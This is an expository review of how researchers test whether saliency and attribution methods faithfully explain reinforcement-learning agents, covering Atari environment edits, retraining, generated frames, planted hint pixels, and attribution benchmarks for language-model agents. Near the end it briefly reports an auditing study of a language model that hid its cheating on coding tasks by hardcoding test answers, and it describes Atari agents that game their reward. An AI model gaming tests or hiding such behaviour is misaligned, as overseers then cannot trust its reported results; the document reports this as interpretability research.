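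*Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses retraining to study agents that learn Breakout and BeamRider from recorded play. Its method, R2RISE, borrows from ROAR but removes moments from the recordings, not features from the observations. For each seed and removal level, it trains 100 agents on recordings with random moments removed, then gives a moment a high score if the agents that trained on it earned high returns when they played. In BeamRider, agents that trained on the highest-scoring moments always beat those that trained on the lowest-scoring ones. In Breakout, the advantage disappeared once agents had more than about 60% of the data. The scores measure how useful each moment is for learning the game, not what a trained agent looks at. The researchers warn that the method is impractical for agents that take days to train.

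Retraining more times gives a better average but doesn't show which features the original agent used. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policies that behave identically but have different feature attributions. The researchers used model checking, an exhaustive mathematical analysis, to confirm that the policies led to the same states with the same probabilities. When the environment changed, the policies behaved differently. Even a retrained agent that behaves exactly like the original may therefore rely on different features.

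## What does changing the environment reveal that masking the input does not?

A counterfactual environment test keeps the original agent and changes the game. The tester edits the game's underlying state, has the game render the frame, and observes what the agent does. The agent never sees a grey patch, and because it isn't retrained, the result applies to the agent that the attribution describes. The tester can also move a feature instead of hiding it, or change one of two features that normally go together without changing the other.

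### Saving, editing and replaying a game

Suppose a saliency map suggests that an Enduro agent steers left because of a car ahead. A tester could check this as follows:

1. Pause the game in a state $s$ and save it, including the state of its random number generator.
2. Make a copy and change one variable, such as the car's lane.
3. Let the game draw both versions, and record the agent's action probabilities for each.
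4. Continue both games with the same random seed, and record the actions and the return.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a control edit, which changes about as many pixels in a part of the frame that the map marks as unimportant.
6. Do all of this from many saved states.

If $e$ is the edit and $F$ draws the screen, the effect on the agent's choice in one state is

$$D_e(s) = \tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi(a \mid F(e(s))) - \pi(a \mid F(s))\right|.$$

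If an attribution map is faithful, editing the features it highlights should affect the agent's actions more, on average, than control edits do. Edits can also test whether the action changes in the expected direction. An agent that avoids the car should steer right when the car moves to the left lane, whereas masking the car can only show that the agent's action changes.

Using the same seed makes the comparison of returns more precise. If each return has variance $\sigma^2$ and the returns of paired games have correlation $\rho$, then

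$$\operatorname{Var}(G' - G) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If the results of the two games have a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs a tenth as many games as with independent seeds. The benefit shrinks as the games diverge, because the same random numbers then apply to different events.

The usual Atari agent sees four frames at once, so if the tester moves a car to another lane only in the fourth frame, the car appears to jump. To avoid this, the tester can edit the three earlier states as well, or let the game run for a few steps before recording the action. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would not work well on agents with a longer memory, because those agents can remember what came before.

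The agent's return is harder to interpret than its action. In a masked rollout, a hidden car is still on the road and the agent can hit it. If the tester removes the car from the game, the return may rise simply because driving has become easier.

### Tools for editing Atari games

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs the original games in an emulator. The games' source code is not public, so to change the games, researchers have either rewritten them or edited the emulator's memory.

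*ToyBox* (2018) took the first route and borrowed its idea of testing from software engineering, where a test checks for a particular behaviour instead of measuring an average score on held-out data. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that a tester can pause, edit and resume at any point. The copies are not exact, but agents trained on them performed similarly to agents trained on the originals.

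The second route relies on the Atari 2600 having only 128 bytes of memory. *OCAtari* (2023) reads the positions and other properties of objects from these bytes or from the image. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) also writes to the memory to recolour cars, stop enemies or change a maze. Its first release had 50 variations of 16 games.

An edit to the environment can fail without warning. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, and the game overwrites one of them at every step, so only a change to the other has an effect. In the original Amidar, enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy that a tester moves would probably jump back to its next scheduled position. A tester should check that an edit is still in place a few steps later.

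HackAtari also can't change anything the game doesn't keep in memory, such as the position of the ladders in the platform game Kangaroo. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 games so that testers can edit every rule and image. The saved state includes the key that generates random events, which makes paired runs straightforward. But small differences between simulators prevent agents trained on the ALE from playing these versions properly, so the tester must first train one on JAXtari. Training on 100 million steps of images takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

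### Aiming, sheltering and dodging

The Breakout experiment by Atrey and colleagues measured the saliency of a tunnel, but not whether the agent aimed at it. Tosch and colleagues had already tested whether a PPO agent aimed at tunnels. For each brick in turn, they removed the others in its column, so that hitting the remaining brick would open a tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit it. The agent hit the bricks in one central column very quickly, and those in the column to its left and some at the upper left a little more slowly. The rest all took about equally long. The agent sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like, which is strong evidence that it was not aiming at tunnels.

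In Space Invaders, three shields protect the player from falling shots. Tosch and colleagues removed two of them to see whether the agent would spend more time under the third. The agent stayed in its usual places whether there were three shields, one, or none.

The Amidar test shows why the tester should watch the agent's actions as well as its score. Tosch and colleagues replaced the enemies' fixed routes with other rules, such as chasing the player on sight, and started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well because it used a jump button that lets the player pass enemies. Without that button, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed routes. Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies and may have memorised their paths.

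Another of their tests makes sense only with a control. They launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, and the agent coped with most of them, including some it may never have seen in training. It scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no player could have scored, because the ball then bounces between the side walls forever.

### The paddle in Pong

Pong agents played far worse when the opponent became invisible, but the unfamiliar screen could itself have caused this. A second edit by Delfosse and colleagues, called LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible. The opponent follows the ball as usual until it hits the ball, then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that watches the ball should find this version easier, since the opponent is often out of position, while an agent that copies the opponent's height will wait in the wrong place.

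A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two sides' points. In the HackAtari experiments, PPO agents averaged 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent, while random play scored −20.1. Agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the ball provides enough information to play well.

Delfosse and colleagues made this discovery after building an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. They noticed that the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue. Saliency maps of image-based agents had also highlighted that paddle, but this had not raised suspicion.

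Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that only altering the environment can expose such shortcuts explicitly. But the decision tree first suggested this shortcut, and the edits to the environment then showed that agents whose policies nobody can read also use it. HackAtari gives a similar case in CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level during training. When testers move the coin, agents still run to the end. Importance maps alone did not reveal this either.

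The LazyEnemy score could instead reflect confusion. When the opponent stands still, the agent sees combinations of opponent height and ball height that it rarely met in training, and these might confuse even an agent that mostly follows the ball. The agent's movements could show which explanation is right. If it copies the opponent, its paddle should stop level with the opponent's, whereas a confused agent would miss in less predictable ways.

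### Agents on simplified games

Blüml and colleagues extended these tests to 17 games and 32 edits, most of which make a game easier or change only its appearance. They tested six deep learning algorithms, and every one did much worse on the edited games overall. The table shows typical scores (averages of the middle half of the results) before and after some of the edits, for three of the algorithms:

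| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

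Recolouring the bricks in Breakout changes far more pixels than recolouring the paddle and ball, but DQN and PPO collapse only when the paddle and ball are recoloured. Unfamiliar colours alone therefore can't explain the collapse. The DQN result conflicts with that of Beylier and colleagues, whose DQN agents lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The agents see greyscale images, so the effect probably depends on how different the new colour looks in greyscale. A tester should therefore try several colours before deciding that an agent does not rely on an object.

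In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. This should be trivial with every car stopped, but DQN never got across. IMPALA, which had not trained on stopped cars either, did slightly better than in the normal game, so the edited game was clearly playable. IMPALA's performance also hardly dropped against the lazy opponent in Pong. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its network or training method could be responsible. They describe their PPO agents' network once as the standard design and once as similar to IMPALA's. If the second description is right, the network is unlikely to be the main reason.

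To check that the edits simplified the games, the researchers asked about 130 people to play one of 15 games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an edited version for another 15. Human scores rose in 13 games and fell in Ms. Pac-Man and in Bank Heist, where the edit adds police cars that constantly chase the player. The agents' scores mostly fell, often to almost nothing. This comparison favours people somewhat, because they played the edited version last, after more practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents could not.

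These results show that agents depend on details that people can do without. They provide less evidence about saliency maps, because Blüml and colleagues compare the edits with maps only for Pong. To validate an attribution method, researchers would have to generate the maps first, use them to predict which edits will lower each agent's performance, and count how often the predictions are right.

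### Has the agent failed or has the task changed?

Retraining can help to interpret a drop in return. Let $J'$ be the expected return in the edited game and $\pi'$ a new agent trained there. Then

$$J'(\pi) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{J'(\pi) - J'(\pi')}_{\text{failure to adapt}} + \underbrace{J'(\pi') - J(\pi)}_{\text{change in the task}}.$$

Applying this formula to the average scores of the PPO agents in the HackAtari study gives the last two columns:

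| Game and edit | Original game | Edited game | New agent, edited game | Failure to adapt | Change in the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −30.7 | 2.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | −1,772 | −84 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | −726 | 678 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,838 |
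| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3,480 |

In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, nearly all of the drop in score comes from the original agent's failure to adapt to the changed environment. In Frostbite, the agent also adapts poorly, but its score barely falls, only because the changed game is easier.

In Kangaroo, agents score nothing once the monkeys are removed, and neither do agents trained on the edited game. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more in total, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that. Removing the monkeys takes away their source of points. People still averaged 12,200 points in this version, but the new agents never found a way to score in 10 million frames of training. The original agents' drop in score shows what they had learned to pursue, but it doesn't measure how much they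 relied on seeing monkeys.

The usual measure of performance change misses this. Blüml and colleagues subtract the score $R$ of a random agent in each version of the game:

$$PC = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|},$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the agent's scores before and after the edit. In Kangaroo, $M'$ and $R'$ are both zero, so the result is −100%, the same as for an agent that failed an easy task. A random agent shows what a player can score without skill, but not what an agent could learn to score.

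### Normal frames from unfamiliar states

A frame that the game draws correctly can still be new to the agent. An Amidar score that starts at 3,000 and counts down looks normal on the screen but never occurs in play, so the agent's response to it depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, just as its response to a grey patch does. Stopped cars in Freeway are also new to the agent, because it has only seen moving traffic.

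Testers can reduce this problem by using only states that the agent could reach by playing differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues guide an agent into unfamiliar states and then show people how it behaves there. In one of the two tasks in their user study, people judged agents better with this method than with existing ones. Reaching a state through play keeps it consistent with the game's rules, but gives the tester less control over which feature changes.

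Many edits also change more than the tester intends. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels changes both the image and which shots the shields block. If a DQN agent then loses most of its score, it may be sensitive to the shields' position, or its usual hiding places may no longer be safe. Comparing its actions immediately after the edit, before any shot lands, with its actions in the unedited game would help to distinguish these explanations. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues similarly warn that some modifications in JAXtari change the objective or the best policy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous.

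Some features can't vary independently. A ball can't change its speed without changing its position in the next frame, and the number of filled segments in Amidar determines how many points the player should have. The tester can make the displayed score disagree with the board, but the resulting state is inconsistent. In Pong, the test is meant to create a mismatch between the paddle and the ball.

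Outside simulators, testers can rarely change one part of the environment and keep the rest the same. They cannot, for example, save the state of a busy junction, move one pedestrian and replay the same traffic. They can stage scenes on a test track or compare many recorded drives that differ in one respect, but the other conditions will never match exactly. A driving simulator allows such controlled changes, but the conclusions then depend on how closely it resembles real driving.

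### Generated frames and learned simulators

A tester who can't edit the environment may be able to use a generative model to draw the altered observation. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) start with an Atari frame and an action $a'$ that the agent didn't choose, then look for a small change to the frame that would make the agent choose $a'$. In one Space Invaders example, an enemy disappears and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

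Their method splits the information in a frame into two parts. An encoder compresses the frame to 16 numbers, and training penalises it if another network can work out the agent's action probabilities from them. A generator then has to redraw the frame from these numbers and the action probabilities together, so it learns which parts of the picture go with which action. To find the new probabilities, the method searches near the agent's internal representation of the frame, which a further network has compressed to a point $z_s$:

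$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \|z - z_s\|^2 + \log\left(1 - \pi(a' \mid z)\right).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second makes $a'$ more likely. The generator draws the result.

Because the search takes place inside the agent's network, the tester must feed the new frame back to the agent to check that it chooses $a'$. The generator draws only the current frame, but the agent receives four. Even a successful check proves little if the frame is unrealistic. Olson and colleagues point out that the agent may give $a'$ a high probability on images that people immediately recognise as fake.

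The generator also makes errors. Networks like this tend to lose small objects, so Olson and colleagues had to adjust the training to keep the bullets in Space Invaders. If training removes too much action-related information from the 16 numbers, the frames become unrealistic, and if it removes too little, they hardly change. Saulières reproduces a frame from this method in which the agent supposedly moves left, although Ms. Pac-Man has vanished. In a frame from a later method, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), she is partly visible. Both methods helped people in user studies, and Olson and colleagues reported that non-experts became better at spotting a flawed agent, but a frame can help a person without being a valid test input.

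Olson and colleagues also tried retrieving real frames. They searched 25 million recorded steps for frames in which the agent had chosen $a'$, and picked the one whose internal representation was closest to that of the current frame. The retrieved frames sometimes differ from the original in many ways, so they don't isolate a cause.

Neither approach would likely have exposed the Pong shortcut. A generator trained on ordinary play learns that the opponent's paddle and the ball move together, so it will tend to redraw both. Recorded frames rarely show the two far apart.

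A learned simulator, a network trained to predict the next observation and reward, would let the tester continue the game after an edit, but it too can be unreliable in unfamiliar states. If it has only seen opponents that follow the ball, holding the paddle still takes it outside its training data, and it might predict that the paddle moves back or that the ball's path bends toward the paddle. Its errors can also compound, since it predicts each frame from the previous one. A lower return could then come from the agent or from the simulator, and the tester would need some real episodes to tell which. Short predictions are safer, and the agent's first few actions after the edit are often enough to check an attribution.

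## Can attributions be checked on agents whose dependence on a feature is known?

When researchers test an attribution by masking, retraining or editing the environment, they don't know for certain what the agent uses. If the attribution fails, the test may be at fault. Researchers can avoid this problem by building an agent that relies on a feature they chose. They then know roughly what a correct attribution looks like, so they can check both the attribution methods and the tests that rank them.

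Suppose agent $H$ learns to play with the help of a cue, and agent $C$ learns in the same way with a useless cue. Let $T(m,\pi)$ be the score a test gives to map $m$ for agent $\pi$, where higher is better. One map marks the cue and another marks the ball. A sound test should give

$$T(m_{\text{cue}},H) > T(m_{\text{ball}},H) \qquad\text{and}\qquad T(m_{\text{cue}},C) < T(m_{\text{ball}},C).$$

The second condition detects a test that is biased towards the cue for reasons unrelated to the agent, for instance because covering bright pixels disturbs any network.

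### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues checked their blur method on agents whose dependence on a feature was known. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame to show which action a strong agent, the expert, was most likely to take. They then trained a new agent to predict the expert's choices from these frames, which it could do by copying the hints. They trained control agents the same way but with random hints, so these agents had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

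The saliency maps distinguished the two kinds of agent in all three games. Both kinds saw hint pixels, so a method that marks anything bright would not have distinguished them. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the result validates their method, because it can pinpoint regions "we already know to be important".

That is slightly too strong, because although the training made the hints useful, the agent could also have learned from the ball, and in some frames the maps highlighted both. A more direct check would be to change the hint to a different action and count how often the agent follows it. Greydanus and colleagues don't report doing this. The altered hint would also look more familiar to the agent than a blurred one, although it would not match the position of the game.

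They also showed 31 students videos of the two agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The shift was seven people. All the students watched the plain videos first, so a second viewing may have helped, but they generally said they changed their minds because the first agent attended to "the green dots". Without the maps, 67.7% thought this agent relied mainly on the ball, and with the maps the same share named the hint pixels.

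### Are planted cues easier to find?

Hint pixels are easy for an attribution method to find because they stay in one place, sit apart from the game and contain the whole answer in every state. They also look out of place, so a person who sees them highlighted becomes suspicious. The opponent's paddle in Pong raised no such suspicion, because a sensible player might watch it too. Greydanus and colleagues also claimed that their Pong agent had overfit to its opponent, but Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims made without an experiment.

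Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading signals in training data to obtain models that verifiably relied on them (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*). Feature attributions and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also indicate that a model depended on a signal it did not use. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals.

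Researchers could make the hint-pixel test harder by using a hint that is correct only some of the time. Changing the hint would then show how strongly each agent relies on it, and a good attribution method should give the same ranking of agents by reliance. They could also hide the hint in the appearance of an ordinary object, such as the shade of the paddle in Breakout.

Researchers can also test attribution methods on a complex machine that people already understand completely. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) observe that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only where they had inserted the feature themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software that also computes gradients. Its memory and screen match those of a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. A researcher can use an attribution method to find which byte of the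 program affected a pixel, then compare the answer with the known mechanism.

The idea follows a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a closely related processor and could not determine how it works. But a console runs a fixed program, so a method that explains it well might fail on a trained network. The gradients are also approximations, because a bit can only be 0 or 1. Maier and colleagues have so far tried the gradients only in a qualitative study of how the joystick affects the screen.

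### Can people guess an agent's goal?

Explanations can also be videos or sentences, which researchers cannot compare with a marked region of the screen. Researchers can put different kinds of explanations on a common scale by measuring how well each one helps someone predict something about the agent.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They gave 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

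| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

SARFA's maps could be faithful despite its low score, because SARFA explains a single action, and agents with different goals may respond to the same ghost. For every goal, the most common answer among people shown a SARFA map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people expect to matter for a goal differ from the ones networks use.

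Some of the correct answers also reflected little understanding of the agent. People who read a description of the next action were right 46.5% of the time about the agent that tried to survive, but they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, whatever the agent's goal was. Forecasts of rewards worked well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards.

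### Predicting actions in CRAFTER-XAI-Bench

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, ask a language model instead of people to predict actions. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, is based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three DQN agents, adding different rewards or penalties for each to encourage particular behaviour (reward shaping). Diamond Seeker earns more for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earns more for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The agents receive a list of facts about the game, such as nearby terrain and inventory, instead of an image.

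Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a state $s$ and a question, such as "Why does the model collect wood?" An explanation system answers the question. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and makes five predictions, each consisting of an edit $e_j$ to the state and the action $\hat a_j$ it expects. The researchers run the agent on the edited states and count the correct predictions:

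$$\text{score} = \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat a_j = \pi(e_j(s))\right].$$

The three sets of rewards make it harder to predict an agent's actions from general knowledge of Crafter, because two agents can choose the same action in the same state for different reasons. But the rewards determine only what each agent learned to pursue, not which features it uses, so the score compares the predictions with the agent's actions rather than with a list of important features.

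The systems could draw on four tools. SHAP scores each feature, MACE searches for small changes to a state that would change the action, and HIGHLIGHTS picks out important moments in an episode. The fourth, State Editing, changes chosen features and reports what the agent then does. The table gives average scores from the main judge and from a smaller one:

| Explanation system | Main judge | Smaller judge |
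|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Raw output of SHAP, MACE and HIGHLIGHTS | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Language model with free use of all four tools | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Language model that plans, uses the tools and writes a draft | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues do not score SHAP and State Editing separately, so their results can't show which is more informative. Output that included SHAP did only slightly better than no tools, and adding State Editing did not help when the language model could use it without restrictions.

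Kim and colleagues' method, FAX (Faithful Agentic XAI), adds a checking stage that splits the draft into separate claims and tests them using State Editing and counterfactuals, with up to three calls per claim. If a draft says that the agent made a pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and see whether the agent still makes one. FAX then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. In a separate comparison using the same drafts, FAX scored 0.40. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without using tools gave 0.18, the same as leaving the draft unchanged, so the improvement came from testing the claims.

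Part of FAX's lead may come from how the benchmark scores explanations. FAX tests claims by editing states, and the judge's predictions are also about edited states. If an explanation reports that the agent sleeps after an edit, the judge can copy that edit and be right without learning anything more general. For this reason, Kim and colleagues gave copied edits only 30% of the normal weight in a separate experiment on tabular data. They do not describe a similar discount for Crafter. Occlusion with black patches had a similar advantage in insertion tests with black masks.

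Kim and colleagues call State Editing "inherently faithful" because it shows what the agent does on the edited input. But it edits the list of facts the agent receives, not the running game, so it can create combinations that never occur in play. For example, an edit could add an iron pickaxe without the achievement for making one. Kim and colleagues recommend treating results from impossible states as inconclusive. State Editing also checks only one action, so it does not measure state shift.

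### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

The experiment on tabular data shows that a good prediction score can be misleading. Kim and colleagues used classifiers for diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where a random explanation should score about 0.5. A language model without tools averaged 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. It could often guess what a classifier would do from general knowledge, such as the link between glucose and diabetes.

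To check this, the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. The language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 for reoffending and from 0.74 to 0.66 for credit risk, but rose from 0.71 to 0.79 for diabetes. The large drop for reoffending suggests that the model relied on assumptions about criminal records, which the new classifier could not use.

To reduce the influence of general knowledge, Kim and colleagues use Crafter as the main benchmark, since the language model without tools scores only 0.14 there. An explanation could still help predict an agent's actions by describing its habits. If Item Hoarder collects wood in most states, the statement "it usually collects wood" predicts many of its actions without identifying any feature that causes them. Predicting that the agent's action stays the same after every edit would be a useful baseline, but the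 study does not report it.

### Repairing a broken agent

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, that would score explanation methods by whether they help a programmer repair an agent. It has no results yet, and the researchers plan to run a pilot next.

The programmer would be a language model that can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent. It would receive an agent with a planted fault and one explanation method, such as saliency maps or Shapley values, which it could use repeatedly to test its ideas. It would then submit a repaired agent. If $P$ is performance on the task, the repair score is

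$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{repaired}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{sound}}-P_{\text{broken}}}\right).$$

The clip sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. If the broken agent earns 20 points, a sound one earns 100 and the repaired one earns 80, the score is 0.75. If the same programmer reaches 0.70 without an explanation, the method is credited with only 0.05. In a second control, the programmer receives a description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in diagnosis. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

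One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a small grid world with treasures worth 1 or 10 points. The agent then prefers a small treasure to a large one two steps further away, because the extra delay reduces the large one's value to $10 \times 0.3^2 = 0.9$ points. A faithful attribution might show that the agent ignores the large treasure, but the cause is a setting in the training code. The programmer could find that setting by reading the code, or miss it despite having an accurate attribution map. A low repair score therefore would not show that an attribution is unfaithful.

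A repair can also succeed without a correct diagnosis. In another planned fault, a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5°C too high. The programmer could retrain the agent on the faulty readings until it learned to compensate, without ever discovering the sensor fault. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might raise the score by "short-circuiting understanding rather than building it", but they argue that repair, though only one purpose of an explanation, is important and easy to measure. They plan to note whether the programmer found the root cause but exclude this from the main score, because they expect such judgments to be subjective.

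Giving the programmer an explanation of a different agent would be a useful further control. If this improved repairs as much as the correct explanation did, the benefit would probably come from the extra instructions or from the prompt to investigate.

The existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, by Olson and colleagues, users evaluated a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw counterfactual frames, but they did not have to repair the agent. The second study tested LEGIBLE, a 2025 method that improved a driving agent's reward by up to 273% without retraining, but it did not compare explanation methods.

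Other evidence suggests that a tool can reveal the right clue without helping the investigator. *AuditBench* (2026) tested AI agents that search for hidden behaviours in language models. One tool found internal features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The investigating agents still asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom instead of the cause.

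They also accept that their planted faults may not represent real ones, which often depend on the details of a particular project. The programmer may have already learned common bugs from its training data, so they plan to include new combinations of faults and compare every result with the score without an explanation. Results will also depend on the instructions and examples supplied with each method, and they intend to publish these instructions and examples.

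Rachum and colleagues argue that a method that fails to help a language model is unlikely to help a person, though success with a language model may not carry over to people. The first claim is doubtful for saliency maps, because a person may notice a pattern in a heatmap that a language model misses. They propose comparing the language model's verdicts with those of about 12 people with programming experience, and would use EvalXRL only as a filter until that comparison is done.

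## How are attributions tested for language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. At each step it reads a transcript of everything so far and adds to it, often with some reasoning followed by a command to a tool such as a search engine. The tool's output joins the transcript, and the agent reads the longer version at the next step. If $H_t$ is the transcript before step $t$, the agent draws its next action from

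$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t).$$

For language-model agents, the features are passages of text. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides transcripts into user instructions, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memory. An attribution scores each passage by how much it mattered.

Removing a retrieved passage can change every later step, as hiding a car can in Enduro. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that has to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returns a passage that names Linda Lingle but not her party. The agent then searches for her name and finds the answer. Without the first passage, it would not know whose party to look up.

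### Deleting a passage

Deleted text is usually less strange to a language model than a grey square is to an Atari agent, because the model's training data includes many incomplete documents. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) examined the effects of erasing important words in reviews and news articles, replacing them with placeholders, or blocking the model's attention to them. The altered texts were still often off-distribution, even for a general instruction-following model. Removing a whole search result leaves more natural text, but the agent may then take the missing result as evidence that the search found nothing.

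The same information may also appear elsewhere in the transcript. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues studied a web agent that chooses from a list of the actions available on a page. Corrupting the list changed the agent's decision only when the agent had no other source for the information. In half of the steps with a valid action, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history. A test that hides only the list would therefore miss its importance, just as occluding one of two interchangeable items on a road sign misses the importance of both.

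When a tester changes a fact in an agent's transcript, the agent's earlier reasoning may still reflect the original fact. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether a file was locked. When the agents' reasoning matched the transcript, they never moved the locked file. When the researchers inserted reasoning from the unlocked version into the locked one, one agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and another in 41 of 104. A tester who edits a fact but keeps the reasoning that followed it will probably underestimate how much the fact mattered. The tester can instead cut the transcript after the edited passage and have the agent rewrite everything that follows.

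### Resampling a sentence

In resampling, the tester cuts off the text just before a chosen sentence and has the agent write many new continuations. This is the text counterpart of on-manifold replacement, with the agent supplying the realistic values.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find which sentences in a model's reasoning matter most to its final answer. Let $S_i$ be a sentence and $T_i$ the sentence that replaces it in a new continuation. $A$ is the final answer when $S_i$ stays, and $A'$ is the answer when the model rewrites it. The importance of $S_i$ is

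$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only continuations in which the new sentence means something different.

One experiment tested DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences each, and generated 100 continuations per sentence, or about 288,000 in total. The continuations that start after one sentence also serve as the comparison for the next sentence, so the experiment didn't need a second set.

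In the resampling tests, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt had the most influence on the final answer. An older method, which stops the model at each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and it starts towards the wrong answer, 20. Sentence 13 sets out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a large rise in accuracy at this sentence. Forcing an immediate answer does not show this rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

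Bogdan and colleagues also masked sentences one at a time, blocking the model's attention to each and measuring the effect on later ones. They acknowledge that this gives the model off-distribution information, so they compared the results with resampling. The two sets of results were positively correlated for 19 of 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. They consider this substantial because masking aims to measure direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones, but the correlation is too weak for one method to replace the other.

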